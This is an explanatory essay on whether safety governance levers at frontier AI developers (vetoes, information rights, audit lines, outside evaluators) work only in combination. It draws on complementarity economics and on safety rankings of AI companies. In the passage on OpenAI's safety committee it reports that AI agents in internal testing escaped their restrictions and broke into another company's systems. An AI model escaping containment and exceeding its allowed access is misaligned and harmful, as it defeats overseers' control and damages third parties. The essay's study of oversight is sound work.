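# Complementarity among safety levers at frontier AI developers: whether single reforms work alone

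## What safety levers are and what it means for them to be complements

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Schuett (2023) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these companies mostly do not follow the best practices in risk governance established in other industries. Managers at frontier developers decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release, and they have strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

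A safety lever is a change to a frontier AI developer's structure, powers or incentives that aims to make its decisions safer. Reformers have proposed many, and some companies have adopted a few. Nobody has settled whether a lever works alone or only in combination with others, a question economists have asked about ordinary business practices since around 1990.

### The levers

A veto is the power to stop a training run, an internal use or a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sharply distinguishes this from the weaker powers to recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. In practice the distinction can be hard to draw. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025 into a for-profit company under a nonprofit parent, it signed a memorandum of understanding on the terms with the California Attorney General (2025). The memorandum allows the nonprofit board's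 Safety and Security Committee to require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, described a milder power, telling Fortune (2025) that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". At other companies, outsiders often cannot tell who holds a veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found it unclear who had the final decision or the right to veto.

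A protected budget is money, staff and computing power that the managers under review cannot withdraw, so reviewers can do work that those managers would rather not pay for. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, NASA sends software that could endanger astronauts to a separate team with its own managers and budget. OpenAI has a partial version of this. The for-profit company must supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

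An independent reporting line is a route to the board that bypasses the managers whose decisions are in question. Schuett suggests using internal audit, a team that reports to the directors and checks how well the company manages risk. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. In a company with both posts, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment.

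Information rights entitle an overseer to access documents, data and staff without management's permission. An overseer with these rights can seek out information instead of waiting for it to reach the board through a reporting line. Kolter may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever that board receives on safety and security. This is useful but falls short of full information rights, because he won't learn through this access about matters that management never brings to the board.

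Board oversight means that directors supervise management on safety and can replace executives. This gives the final say to people who do not run the product, so much depends on who picks the directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect directors to four of Anthropic's seven board seats as of October 2026, ahead of a planned share offering. One of those four seats was vacant at the time and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust had less control over the board in practice than its formal majority implied.

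Protecting staff who raise concerns brings out information they would otherwise keep to themselves. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Rosenbacke and colleagues model their approach on Toyota, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished.

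Access for outside evaluators is supposed to give the public a judgement that does not come from the company itself. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. How useful such access is depends on its terms. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. In November, OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI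 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Comparing a lever with and without its partner

Two safety levers, A and B, are complements if A adds more when B is in place than when B is absent. They are substitutes if A adds less when B is in place. If A adds the same amount either way, they are additive, and their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects.

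In symbols, let f(a, b) stand for how well the company does on whatever outcome matters. The first number in the brackets is 1 if the company has lever A and 0 if it does not; the second number does the same for lever B. The levers are complements when

f(1,1) − f(0,1) > f(1,0) − f(0,0)

Both terms on the left include B, so their difference is the gain from adding A when B is already in place. Neither term on the right includes B, so their difference is the gain from A alone. If the left side is smaller than the right, the levers are substitutes, and if the two sides are equal, the levers are additive.

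*In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2002) applied this test to Belgian manufacturers, with a firm's own research as one activity and its purchase of outside technology as the other. The paper uses Π, for performance, in place of f, and ≥ in place of >. Under ≥, activities whose effects simply add up count as borderline complements. The strict sign excludes them, which matters here because much of the disagreement over safety levers is about whether their effects can simply be added up.

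To illustrate the test, suppose that over some years a company prepares 100 releases that it ought to stop. The table uses invented figures to show how many it does stop under each arrangement.

| | Without information rights | With information rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a veto** | 5 | 10 |
| **With a veto** | 8 | 50 |

Let A be the veto and B the information rights. The veto adds 8 − 5 = 3 stopped releases without information rights and 50 − 10 = 40 with them. A gap like this could easily arise because an overseer with only a veto will catch just the few cases that are obvious from outside, and one with only information rights has to rely on persuasion. With both, the same overseer can also find the less obvious cases and stop them.

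The test gives the same result for information rights. They stop 5 more releases without the veto and 42 more with it, a difference of 37, which is also the difference between the veto's 3 and 40. Those 37 releases are the interaction, the part of the result that neither lever produces without the other. If the levers were additive, the company with both would have stopped 13 releases (the original 5, plus 3 from the veto and 5 from information rights). The levers are complements if the total is above 13 and substitutes if it is below.

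Safety levers can plausibly be substitutes too. If an internal audit team and outside evaluators study the same test results, they will find many of the same faults, so the second group adds less than it would have alone. Schuett describes a version of this in ordinary companies, where several teams report to the board without coordinating, duplicate one another's work and leave the directors with "assurance fatigue".

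Whether two levers are complements depends on what f counts. The table counts only the releases that the company was right to stop. An overly cautious person with a veto would also stop harmless releases, and subtracting the benefits lost that way might change how the same two levers interact.

Whether two levers are complements also depends on how strong they already are. Suppose the veto alone stopped 60 of the 100 releases and information rights alone also stopped 60. Adding both gains to the baseline would predict 115 stopped releases, more than the total, so the two would have to be substitutes. The same pair can therefore be complements when both levers are weak and substitutes when both are strong. "Complement" describes how a pair of levers works in a given setting, not a fixed property of either lever.

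That companies tend to adopt two levers together does not show whether the levers are complements. Leaders who worry about safety may install both a veto and an audit team even if neither makes the other more useful. Cassiman and Veugelers warn more generally that when firms differ in ways the researcher cannot observe, a correlation between adopted practices is neither necessary nor sufficient for complementarity.

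Each added lever doubles the number of arrangements to compare, so seven levers, each present or absent, make 128. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, note that the theory allows for an extreme case in which changing one element achieves little unless many or all of the others also change. The studies they reviewed gave mixed support for complementarity between individual practices and stronger support for it across whole systems.

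### Hollow levers, weak levers and levers that managers get round

A lever is hollow when it exists on paper but changes almost nothing because its complements are missing. In the hypothetical, the veto without information rights is close to hollow. The term is harder to apply than it looks because it includes a claim about cause. Calling a lever hollow requires reason to think it would have an effect if the missing complement were added, as well as evidence that it has little effect now.

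Some levers would add little even when combined with others. If the company with both levers in the table stopped 14 releases instead of 50, the veto would stop 3 more releases without information and 4 more with it. If a budget and a reporting line did not make the veto more effective either, it would be weak even alongside other levers, and a reformer would do better to put the effort elsewhere.

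In other cases the lever would work if managers respected it, but they evade it or break it. They might call a release a "preview", or ship it without asking. Rosenbacke and colleagues list several ways in which a half-adopted reform can fail, some of which are evasion and others hollow levers. A list of triggers drafted so that the stop never applies is evasion in advance, because the overseer could know everything and still have no right to act. A supervisory team that is independent in name, while the company chooses its members and can end its contract, is hollow because it lacks secure funding and tenure. The two categories overlap somewhat, since an overseer with good information will also catch more evasion, but a hollow lever needs its complement, while an evaded one needs a better rule or a penalty.

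OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows how hard the diagnosis can be from outside. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the company's restructuring, cites Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no pushback. So the committee has at least some power over releases, though the public does not know what the delays achieved. Then, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

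If it had not heard, it lacked the information it needed to use its power. If it had heard and let the tests continue, it either judged badly or lacked the nerve to intervene. It also may not have had the authority to stop the tests. The memorandum expressly mentions halting releases, and OpenAI has not explained which other decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security". All three explanations fit the public record, and each would require a different fix.

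Rosenbacke and colleagues would want a stop to be tested, because one that nobody has ever used or tried out is "a claim, not a fact". They are equally wary of counting stops, because frequent ones may reflect either a vigilant overseer or sloppy work earlier in the process. They prefer to count how many decisions changed after being challenged, which is probably the closest measure of f that a company could publish today.

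### Four positions

One view is that safety levers work only in combination, so a company that adopts them one at a time should expect them to have little effect. Stelling and colleagues took a different approach, scoring company policies on 65 weighted criteria and adding up the results, which gives each safeguard the same credit regardless of which others are in place. Others would focus on one strong lever, such as control over who sits on the board, and expect it to provide most of the safety benefit. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to start with one modest reform, publishing who can stop what. They accept that their measures depend on one another, but argue that almost all of the fifty older safeguards they examined, from the referee to the bank supervisor, began as one rule applied at one point.

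Some of these positions are compatible. Someone can believe that a bundle of reforms is the goal and that a single reform is the way to reach it. The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts, such as how much a lever achieves without its complements. A veto that stops only 3 releases out of 100 is poor, but one that stops 25 is not. People also disagree about whether half a bundle does harm by reassuring those who would otherwise have kept watch, and whether the interactions between levers are large enough to change a ranking that ignores them.

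A lever may also be able to secure its own complements. An overseer with a veto but no right to information can refuse to clear a release until it gets the data. Kolter's testimony suggests that something like this has happened at OpenAI. He said that, besides making the two formal requests, the committee had many times asked for more information before a final review, and that asking had delayed the model.

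## The case that levers work only in bundles

OpenAI's safety committee could get information by delaying a model only because its approval already mattered. A reviewer whom managers can ignore gains nothing by refusing to approve. On the view that levers work only in bundles, this is the normal case, because each lever depends on the others to be effective, and a company that adopts only one will see almost no results. The theory behind this view comes from the economics of factories.

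### Why factories changed everything at once

In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) sought to explain why mass producers were giving way to flexible firms that made many products, emphasised quality and responded quickly to the market, using advanced equipment and new forms of organisation. They modelled a firm that chooses whatever arrangement serves it best, and the model reproduced much of this pattern.

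The features belong together because each makes the others more profitable. Machines that switch cheaply between products are worth little to a company that makes only one, and a broad product line is expensive if the machines take days to reset. Cheap switching makes short production runs economical, so the company can produce to order instead of filling a warehouse. Without that stock, a bad batch delays customers' orders immediately, which makes it more valuable to train workers to fix faults on the spot. A manager who bought the flexible machines but changed nothing else would be paying for flexibility the factory didn't use.

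A later essay by Milgrom and Roberts, *Complementarities and Systems* (1994), extends the test for complements from two levers to any number of practices. Mathematicians call a payoff that passes it supermodular. Let x and y be two arrangements that a company might choose. Write x ∧ y for the arrangement that takes the lower of the two settings on every practice, and x ∨ y for the one that takes the higher. The payoff f is supermodular if, for every x and y,

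f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y)

If x is a company with only a veto and y a company with only information rights, this is the earlier comparison of what a veto adds without information and with it. With more than two levers, Milgrom and Roberts note that one can check a supermodular function two variables at a time, holding the others fixed. Seven levers make 21 pairs, and the inequality has to hold for each pair under all 32 settings of the other five. Anyone who claims that these seven safety levers are complements in the strict sense is therefore asserting 672 inequalities about companies that outsiders can barely see into.

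If all the inequalities hold, the gain from adopting all the reforms is at least as large as the sum of the gains from adopting each one alone. The combined gain can be positive even if each reform would make matters worse by itself.

The essay's main example is large Japanese firms after the Second World War, which hired permanent staff almost only into entry-level jobs and hardly ever dismissed them. If no large firm hires people in mid-career, someone who loses a job at forty will probably never find a comparable one, and few people would accept that risk without a promise of security. A firm can keep that promise more easily when rivals don't poach its staff, because otherwise the best employees would leave for better pay and the firm would be left with those nobody else wanted. Staff who cannot easily leave must also worry that the firm will exploit them later. Japanese employees had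 some protection from this because the typical board consisted almost entirely of the firm's own senior managers, who had spent their careers among them.

Outside directors, a standard recommendation in Western corporate governance, had almost no role in this Japanese system. That is a reason to be wary of ranking governance practices in isolation. Milgrom and Roberts report that attempts to copy single Japanese practices abroad often failed, while some firms that adopted many of them at about the same time did very well.

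### Getting stuck and moving together

Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, picture a company's options as a landscape. Each point is a combination of practices, and its height is how well the company does with that combination. If the practices do not interact, the landscape has a single peak, and a manager can reach it by improving one practice at a time. Interactions can produce several peaks. A company on a low peak does worse if it changes any single practice, even if a different combination would work much better.

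Their example is Californian wine. Robert Mondavi made premium wine largely by hand, aged it in small oak barrels and promoted it through tastings and tours. E. & J. Gallo made cheap wine in plants that looked like oil refineries, aged it in steel tanks and advertised heavily. Both companies did well. If Gallo had switched to oak barrels and changed nothing else, it would mostly have added to its costs.

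It is less clear how often complementarity creates such traps, as scholars disagree about its effect on the number of peaks, according to *Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes* (2019). Where a trap exists, it is particularly hard on reformers, because changing many things at once is difficult and most real reforms come in pieces. Milgrom and Roberts warn that performance may be much worse than at the start until the last piece is in place. The people in charge may abandon the plan before then. A survey of European firms from 1992 to 1996, *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, found a milder problem, which was that piecemeal changes brought little benefit, apart from those in information technology.

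The interactions that keep a company from changing can also make a change much larger. Let θ stand for outside conditions, such as the price of computers, and x*(θ) for the company's best arrangement under those conditions. If the payoff is supermodular and a rise in θ makes some practices more valuable and none less so, then no element of x*(θ) falls when θ rises. For example, cheaper computers make flexible machines more worth buying. The machines make a broad product line more profitable, which makes versatile workers more valuable, which makes the machines even more worth buying. Each practice changes more than it would if the others stayed fixed, and the changes tend to continue once they have begun.

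The same momentum works in reverse, so an AI developer can lose most of its safety system without anyone deciding to dismantle it. Suppose the developer cuts its testing budget. The person with the veto then has fewer findings to act on, so managers see less reason to maintain the reporting line that carries those findings, and engineers who notice that nothing comes of their reports stop writing them.

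This argument is harder to apply to safety than to factories because the best arrangement depends on who is choosing. Milgrom and Roberts mostly describe Japan as if the whole economy shared the aim of producing value, and a factory owner likewise wants the factory's parts to work. Managers at an AI developer may want something different from what the public wants. If they care about both looking responsible and launching on time, it suits them to give an overseer a veto but not the information needed to use it. Providing the information would cause delays, and abolishing the veto would bring bad publicity. An ineffective lever can therefore suit managers better than any nearby alternative while serving the public badly, and in that case managers' experiments will not lead them to replace it.

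### Pay as part of the system

Managers' aims depend partly on how the company pays them. *The Firm as an Incentive System* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1994) treats pay as one of three complementary instruments, along with the worker's ownership of assets and freedom from direct control. Holmström and Milgrom expected to find all three strong together or weak together.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates the idea with sales forces in the electronics industry. Some manufacturers sold through independent agents, who were paid entirely by commission, kept the long-term value of their customer relationships and could sell other firms' products. Others used employees on a fixed wage, who owned none of that value and could sell only for their employer. Both systems are coherent, but mixing their features would create bad incentives. An employee on high commission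 with no stake in future customer relationships would neglect them to chase quick sales. An independent agent on a fixed wage would have a strong incentive to spend time selling other firms' products instead.

Holmström also calls rules a substitute for performance pay, which is equivalent to saying that strict rules complement low commissions. Both mean that strict rules do more good where commissions are low than where they are high. Whether a pair counts as substitutes or complements can therefore depend on which direction of change one calls "more".

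The part of this theory most relevant to safety concerns work that is hard to measure. Suppose an employee divides a fixed amount of attention between sales, which the firm can count, and the firm's reputation, which it can measure only poorly. The firm can encourage the employee to protect its reputation by rewarding that work, however poor the measure, or by paying a smaller commission on sales, so that the employee loses less money by spending time on reputation. In the extreme case, where the two tasks compete for the same hours, reputation is essential and the firm cannot measure it at all, the best bonus on sales is zero.

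Safety at an AI developer is a lot like reputation in this model, and launches are a lot like sales. Holmström thinks a similar imbalance probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Finding oil is easy to measure, whereas a small delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry almost no risk, so people under pressure put it off. Wells Fargo measured branch managers' sales daily, and some managers opened accounts their customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

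A reformer who added a safety veto at a company with large launch bonuses would leave a strong opposing incentive in place. Still, it isn't clear that a veto and lower bonuses are complements. Managers with no bonus at stake would resist a stop less, which would make the veto more effective, but they would also propose fewer reckless launches, so the veto would be needed less often. The theory does support considering the two together. High piece rates worked at Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, and at Safelite, which replaces windshields, but Holmström notes that each company had to make matching changes to its organisation to avoid the usual problems.

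### Four steps to stopping a release

Suppose a company is about to release a model that would help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen. For the company to stop the release, someone has to detect the problem, and the finding has to reach a person with the power to act. That person has to decide to stop it, and the people running the release have to obey.

Different levers serve different steps. A protected budget and access for outside evaluators mainly help detection. An independent reporting line carries the finding to the person who decides, and protection for staff who raise concerns makes it more likely that someone will report it. The person who decides needs a veto to stop the release. Obedience to that decision depends mostly on board oversight, because executives have a reason to comply if they know the directors can replace them. Information rights let an overseer look for problems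 that nobody has reported and later check that the release has really stopped. One could reasonably assign some of these levers to other steps.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) models processes in which one failure can ruin the whole product. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. In the model, expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the share of the product's value that survives one task. One q near zero ruins the product however good the others are. Quantity can't make up for quality either, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

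Now suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the four steps toward stopping the release succeeds with probability 0.3, and that a lever raises its step's probability to 0.9. The last column, used later, subtracts a cost for each lever.

| Levers in place | Chance of stopping the release | Gain from the latest lever | Chance minus 10 points per lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81% | – | 0.81 |
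| 1 | 2.43% | 1.62 points | −7.57 |
| 2 | 7.29% | 4.86 points | −12.71 |
| 3 | 21.87% | 14.58 points | −8.13 |
| 4 | 65.61% | 43.74 points | 25.61 |

With no levers, the chain succeeds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081 of the time, or 0.81%. Any one lever alone adds 1.62 percentage points, so the four separate gains sum to 6.48 points. Adopting all four together adds 64.8 points, ten times as much. The last lever adds 27 times as much as the first, although each improves its own step by the same amount. With all four levers, about a third of dangerous releases still get through.

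One lever would triple a company's chance of stopping a dangerous release, from roughly 1 in 123 to 1 in 41. But with only a few such releases to judge by, the company would most likely see no stops before or after the reform, and it might well conclude that the lever was useless.

Every later lever also produces a tripling. The four levers do not interact in proportional terms, and the complementarity appears only when one counts releases. Counting releases is right if the harm comes from each dangerous model that is released, but a critic could fairly say that the choice of scale accounts for some of how large the effect looks in the table.

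No lever does harm in the chain itself, so a patient company could add them one at a time. It gets stuck only if levers are costly enough. Suppose each lever costs the company as much as it would gain from a 10-point increase in the chance of a stop. The last column shows that one lever leaves the company worse off, two are worse than one, and even three are worse than none. Only the fourth puts it ahead. Having no levers is therefore a local peak, and managers who judged each reform by its own results would drop the first one, a decision the figures would support. If a lever cost only 1 point, the first would leave the company better off, and it would not get stuck.

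Kremer concludes that firms with skilled workers in every job but one will bid the most for a skilled worker in the last job, because the worker adds most there. Likewise, an AI developer that had strengthened three of the four steps would gain far more from strengthening the fourth than a developer that had strengthened none. If developers respond to this incentive, some should become thoroughly safe while others leave all four steps weak.

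### When the steps do not form a chain

The tenfold figure depends heavily on how weak the company is at the start. If every step starts at 0.7 instead of 0.3, the chain succeeds 24% of the time before any reform. One lever then adds 6.9 points and all four add 41.6, which is only about one and a half times the sum of the single gains. Levers are still complements in such a company, but they don't work only in bundles. And if three steps are already at 0.9, raising the fourth from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 43.7 points by itself. Testimony that OpenAI's committee twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance suggests that obedience, at least, may be better than 0.3 there, though two requests are weak evidence.

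The arithmetic also assumes that every step is necessary, but some companies let people skip one. At Toyota, any worker may stop the line without first reporting the problem to a manager. If employees could stop the release in the same way, three steps would remain, and three steps that each succeed with probability 0.3 all succeed 2.7% of the time. Removing the reporting step would therefore help slightly more than raising its probability of success to 0.9.

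The argument also requires that there be no other way to stop a dangerous release. If a regulator or a public outcry stopped 30% of dangerous releases whatever happened inside the company, the four levers together would add 45.4 points instead of 64.8. Each single lever's gain would shrink in the same proportion, so the joint gain would still be ten times the sum of the single gains. The internal levers would still complement one another, but the outside route would substitute for all of them. Doubling its success rate to 60% would add about 30 points where the internal chain is weak and only 10 where it is strong. A parallel safeguard like this can achieve a good deal without any bundle.

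The remaining assumption is that the steps succeed or fail independently. In practice, the same releases may pass or fail at every step. Some dangers are so blatant that people detect, report and act on them without any lever, while others are unclear at every step. In the extreme case, the same 30% of releases pass all four steps, so the company stops 30% of releases, far more than the 0.81% it would stop if the steps were independent. But raising one step to 0.9 achieves nothing, because each release that newly passes it fails at another step. If the same 90% of releases pass every step once all four levers are in place, the first three levers add nothing and the fourth adds 60 points. This kind of dependence makes the company safer at the outset but also strengthens the case for bundles.

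Joint failure can also undermine the case, depending on its cause. If one executive denies the testing team resources, suppresses reports, talks the committee out of stopping and ignores the committee when it insists, all four steps fail for the same reason. Replacing that executive might repair all four without any other reform.

A lever meant for one step may also change another, because people respond to it. Suppose a veto raises the decision step to 0.9, and engineers, seeing that someone might now act on their reports, raise reporting from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance of a stop becomes 4.86%, double what the veto would achieve if reporting stayed the same. Milgrom and Roberts describe situations like this, where one party doing more makes it worthwhile for others to do more, as games with strategic complementarities. People's reactions can just as easily cancel a lever's effect. If better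 detection triples the number of findings and the committee, tired of warnings, becomes a third as likely to act on each, the chance of a stop falls back to 0.81%.

### Which practices are complements

None of this establishes that any particular safety levers are complements. Ennen and Richter point out that the theory gives little guidance on which elements of an organisation complement each other, or under what conditions, so researchers have to recognise complements by their effects. If each lever is assigned to one step of a chain and the steps are multiplied, complementarity looks inevitable, but only because it follows from the multiplication.

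The interaction between two practices can also depend on a third. In Porter and Siggelkow's example, a clothing retailer considering daily deliveries would gain more from them if its shops also ordered daily, but only if the tills tracked sales so that the shops knew what to order. The same is true of the four-step chain. Improving reporting and decision together yields 3.24 points more than the sum of their separate gains when detection and obedience are at 0.3. This extra gain is nine times as large, at 29.16 points, when detection and obedience are at 0.9.

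A researcher who studied vetoes and reporting lines at companies with poor testing teams might find almost no interaction and wrongly conclude that their effects simply add up. Ennen and Richter similarly suggest that when studies find no complementarity between a few practices, the researchers may not yet have understood all the factors at work. This explanation is reasonable, but a believer in bundles could use it to excuse any disappointing result by naming another missing lever afterwards. The claim is testable only if its supporters say in advance which levers make up the bundle.

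They would also need figures from AI developers to replace the invented 0.3. A company could produce rough ones by counting how many serious problems its testers found in a year, how many of those reached someone with a veto, how many led to an order to stop, and how many of the orders held. Detection would be the hardest step to estimate, because the count would leave out every problem the testers missed.

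## The case for scoring and ranking levers one at a time

Outsiders have no such counts. People who compare AI companies usually break safety into separate practices, judge each one by itself and combine the results.

An early example is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey about companies that want to build AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. The researchers sent 92 experts 50 statements about what these companies should do. The 51 who replied, from AI companies, universities and civil society, agreed on average with every statement. Five practices each had 98% agreement: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, letting third parties audit models, restricting how people use them, and red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults).

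Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues offered the list as a foundation for standards. It suits that purpose because a regulator can require the items one by one. The list is weaker evidence about how the practices work, because someone who thought the 50 practices worked only in combination would also have agreed with all 50.

### From 65 criteria to one number

In a study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues turned this approach into a score. They assessed twelve safety frameworks, which are policies that set out how a company will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks. The 65 criteria they used come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

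For each criterion, a researcher gave each company one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions a practice gets 0%, and one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50%. Wording such as "we will" earns a higher mark than "we may consider". Two other researchers then checked all 780 marks for consistency.

Each criterion belongs to a group, and each group belongs to one of four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The most a criterion can add to a company's total is its own weight multiplied by the weights of its group and dimension. For example, the executive risk officer criterion is one of six equally weighted criteria in a group that makes up 20% of governance, which makes up 25% of the total. A perfect mark on that criterion is therefore worth 0.25 ×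 0.20 × 0.167, or about 0.8 points out of 100.

| Criterion | Weights multiplied | Most it can add (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the known risks | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5.0 |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25 |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5 |
| Internal audit | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5 |
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 25% × 25% × 25% | 1.6 |
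| Executive risk officer | 25% × 20% × 16.7% | 0.8 |
| Culture of speaking up | 25% × 10% × 33% | 0.8 |

The weights Stelling and colleagues use to assess companies also rank levers. A board committee counts three times as much as a risk officer, whatever else the company has. The researchers chose the weights using their own judgement of how much each criterion matters.

Anthropic's result shows how the marks are combined. It scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while no other company scored above 25% for a risk officer. On the other five criteria in that group, Anthropic scored 10% for an advisory committee, 50% for tracking risks, 25% for people who can challenge management, 75% for reporting to senior management and the board, and 0% for a central risk function. The six marks average 39%. With the other governance groups included, Anthropic scored 49% for governance. It scored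 26%, 21% and 41% on the other dimensions, for a total of 34%.

That was the highest score of the twelve. OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. Improving one lever would have brought OpenAI about level with Anthropic. OpenAI scored zero on internal audit, and a commitment as good as Microsoft's, which earned 50%, would have added 1.25 points to its total. The ranking is also out of date, because it covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and in February 2026 the company adopted a new version that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

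### The best of every company

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the highest mark any company had earned on each criterion, using the same weights. The ceiling was 54%, three times the median. Governance had the widest gap of the four dimensions, with a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banking or aviation but mostly haven't, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

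The 75% describes a composite company. It has Microsoft's named risk owners, the management risk committee of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, Anthropic's risk officer and outside trust, and OpenAI's advisory group and board committee. The figure is sound as a description of documents, since each of these commitments appears in some company's framework. It is sound as a forecast of safety only if the parts work as well together as they do apart. At Anthropic the chief executive and the risk officer make the final determination, while G42 has a governance board of four officials. A company that adopted both arrangements would have to work out who decides. But the composite's auditors would have a board committee to report to, which might make both the auditors and the committee more useful than they are at the companies they came from. As a forecast of safety, the 75% ceiling could therefore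 be too high or too low.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a practice effective at one company may not transfer to another. They also note that 16 of the 65 best marks came from companies outside the five leading developers, and that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, earned several of the best governance marks.

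### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves more to judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition of the index in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew about, and each could choose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

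Reviewers who choose their own weights can consider how one practice affects another. The Index credits Meta with a reasonable whistleblowing policy but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It calls xAI's risk thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure links crossing one to a decision about release. The thresholds are a hollow lever if such a procedure would have made them effective. Readers cannot see how much these judgements affected a grade, because the individual grades are confidential. The Future of Life Institute also concedes that letting experts choose their own weights makes the panel less consistent.

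The overall score is a plain average of the domain scores, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety. Information sharing includes whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and existential safety covers preparation for AI that may match or exceed human abilities.

The two rankings order some companies differently. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the Index gives Meta a D+ and Google DeepMind a C. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their decision to count only commitments in the frameworks, while other assessments also cover factors such as safety research. So the choice of what to count can change the order of companies, even without considering interactions between levers.

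### Why assessors score levers separately

A score on a single criterion is easier to check than a claim about how two levers interact. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 marks, so anyone who doubts that G42 has a risk committee can look up the evidence. Readers have no similar record to consult on whether that committee makes G42's auditors more effective.

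Companies can also use separate marks to see what to fix. The Index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. Managers find it harder to call a practice unworkable when a rival has already adopted it.

Adding up marks also rewards a company for starting. Managers who judged the first lever in the four-step chain by its results might have dropped it. Under a weighted score, the company gets full credit for that lever as soon as it adopts it, which gives managers a reason to keep it until the others are in place. But it also gives them a reason to adopt the easiest levers and stop there.

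Fixed criteria make backsliding visible. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In its August framework it wrote only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications, and Stelling and colleagues lowered several of its marks. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition of its index for the same purpose. Small changes in score still mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the 2026 edition because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, while the institute added two indicators and a reviewer. xAI's larger fall, from 1.17 to 0.65, is harder to dismiss.

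Assessors hope that publicity will change what companies do. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may improve because they want to be seen as "best in class". The evidence for this is thin. Stelling and colleagues cite general research on corporate reputation and, presumably by mistake, a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The companies might have retreated further without the scores, but there is no unscored group of leading developers to compare them with.

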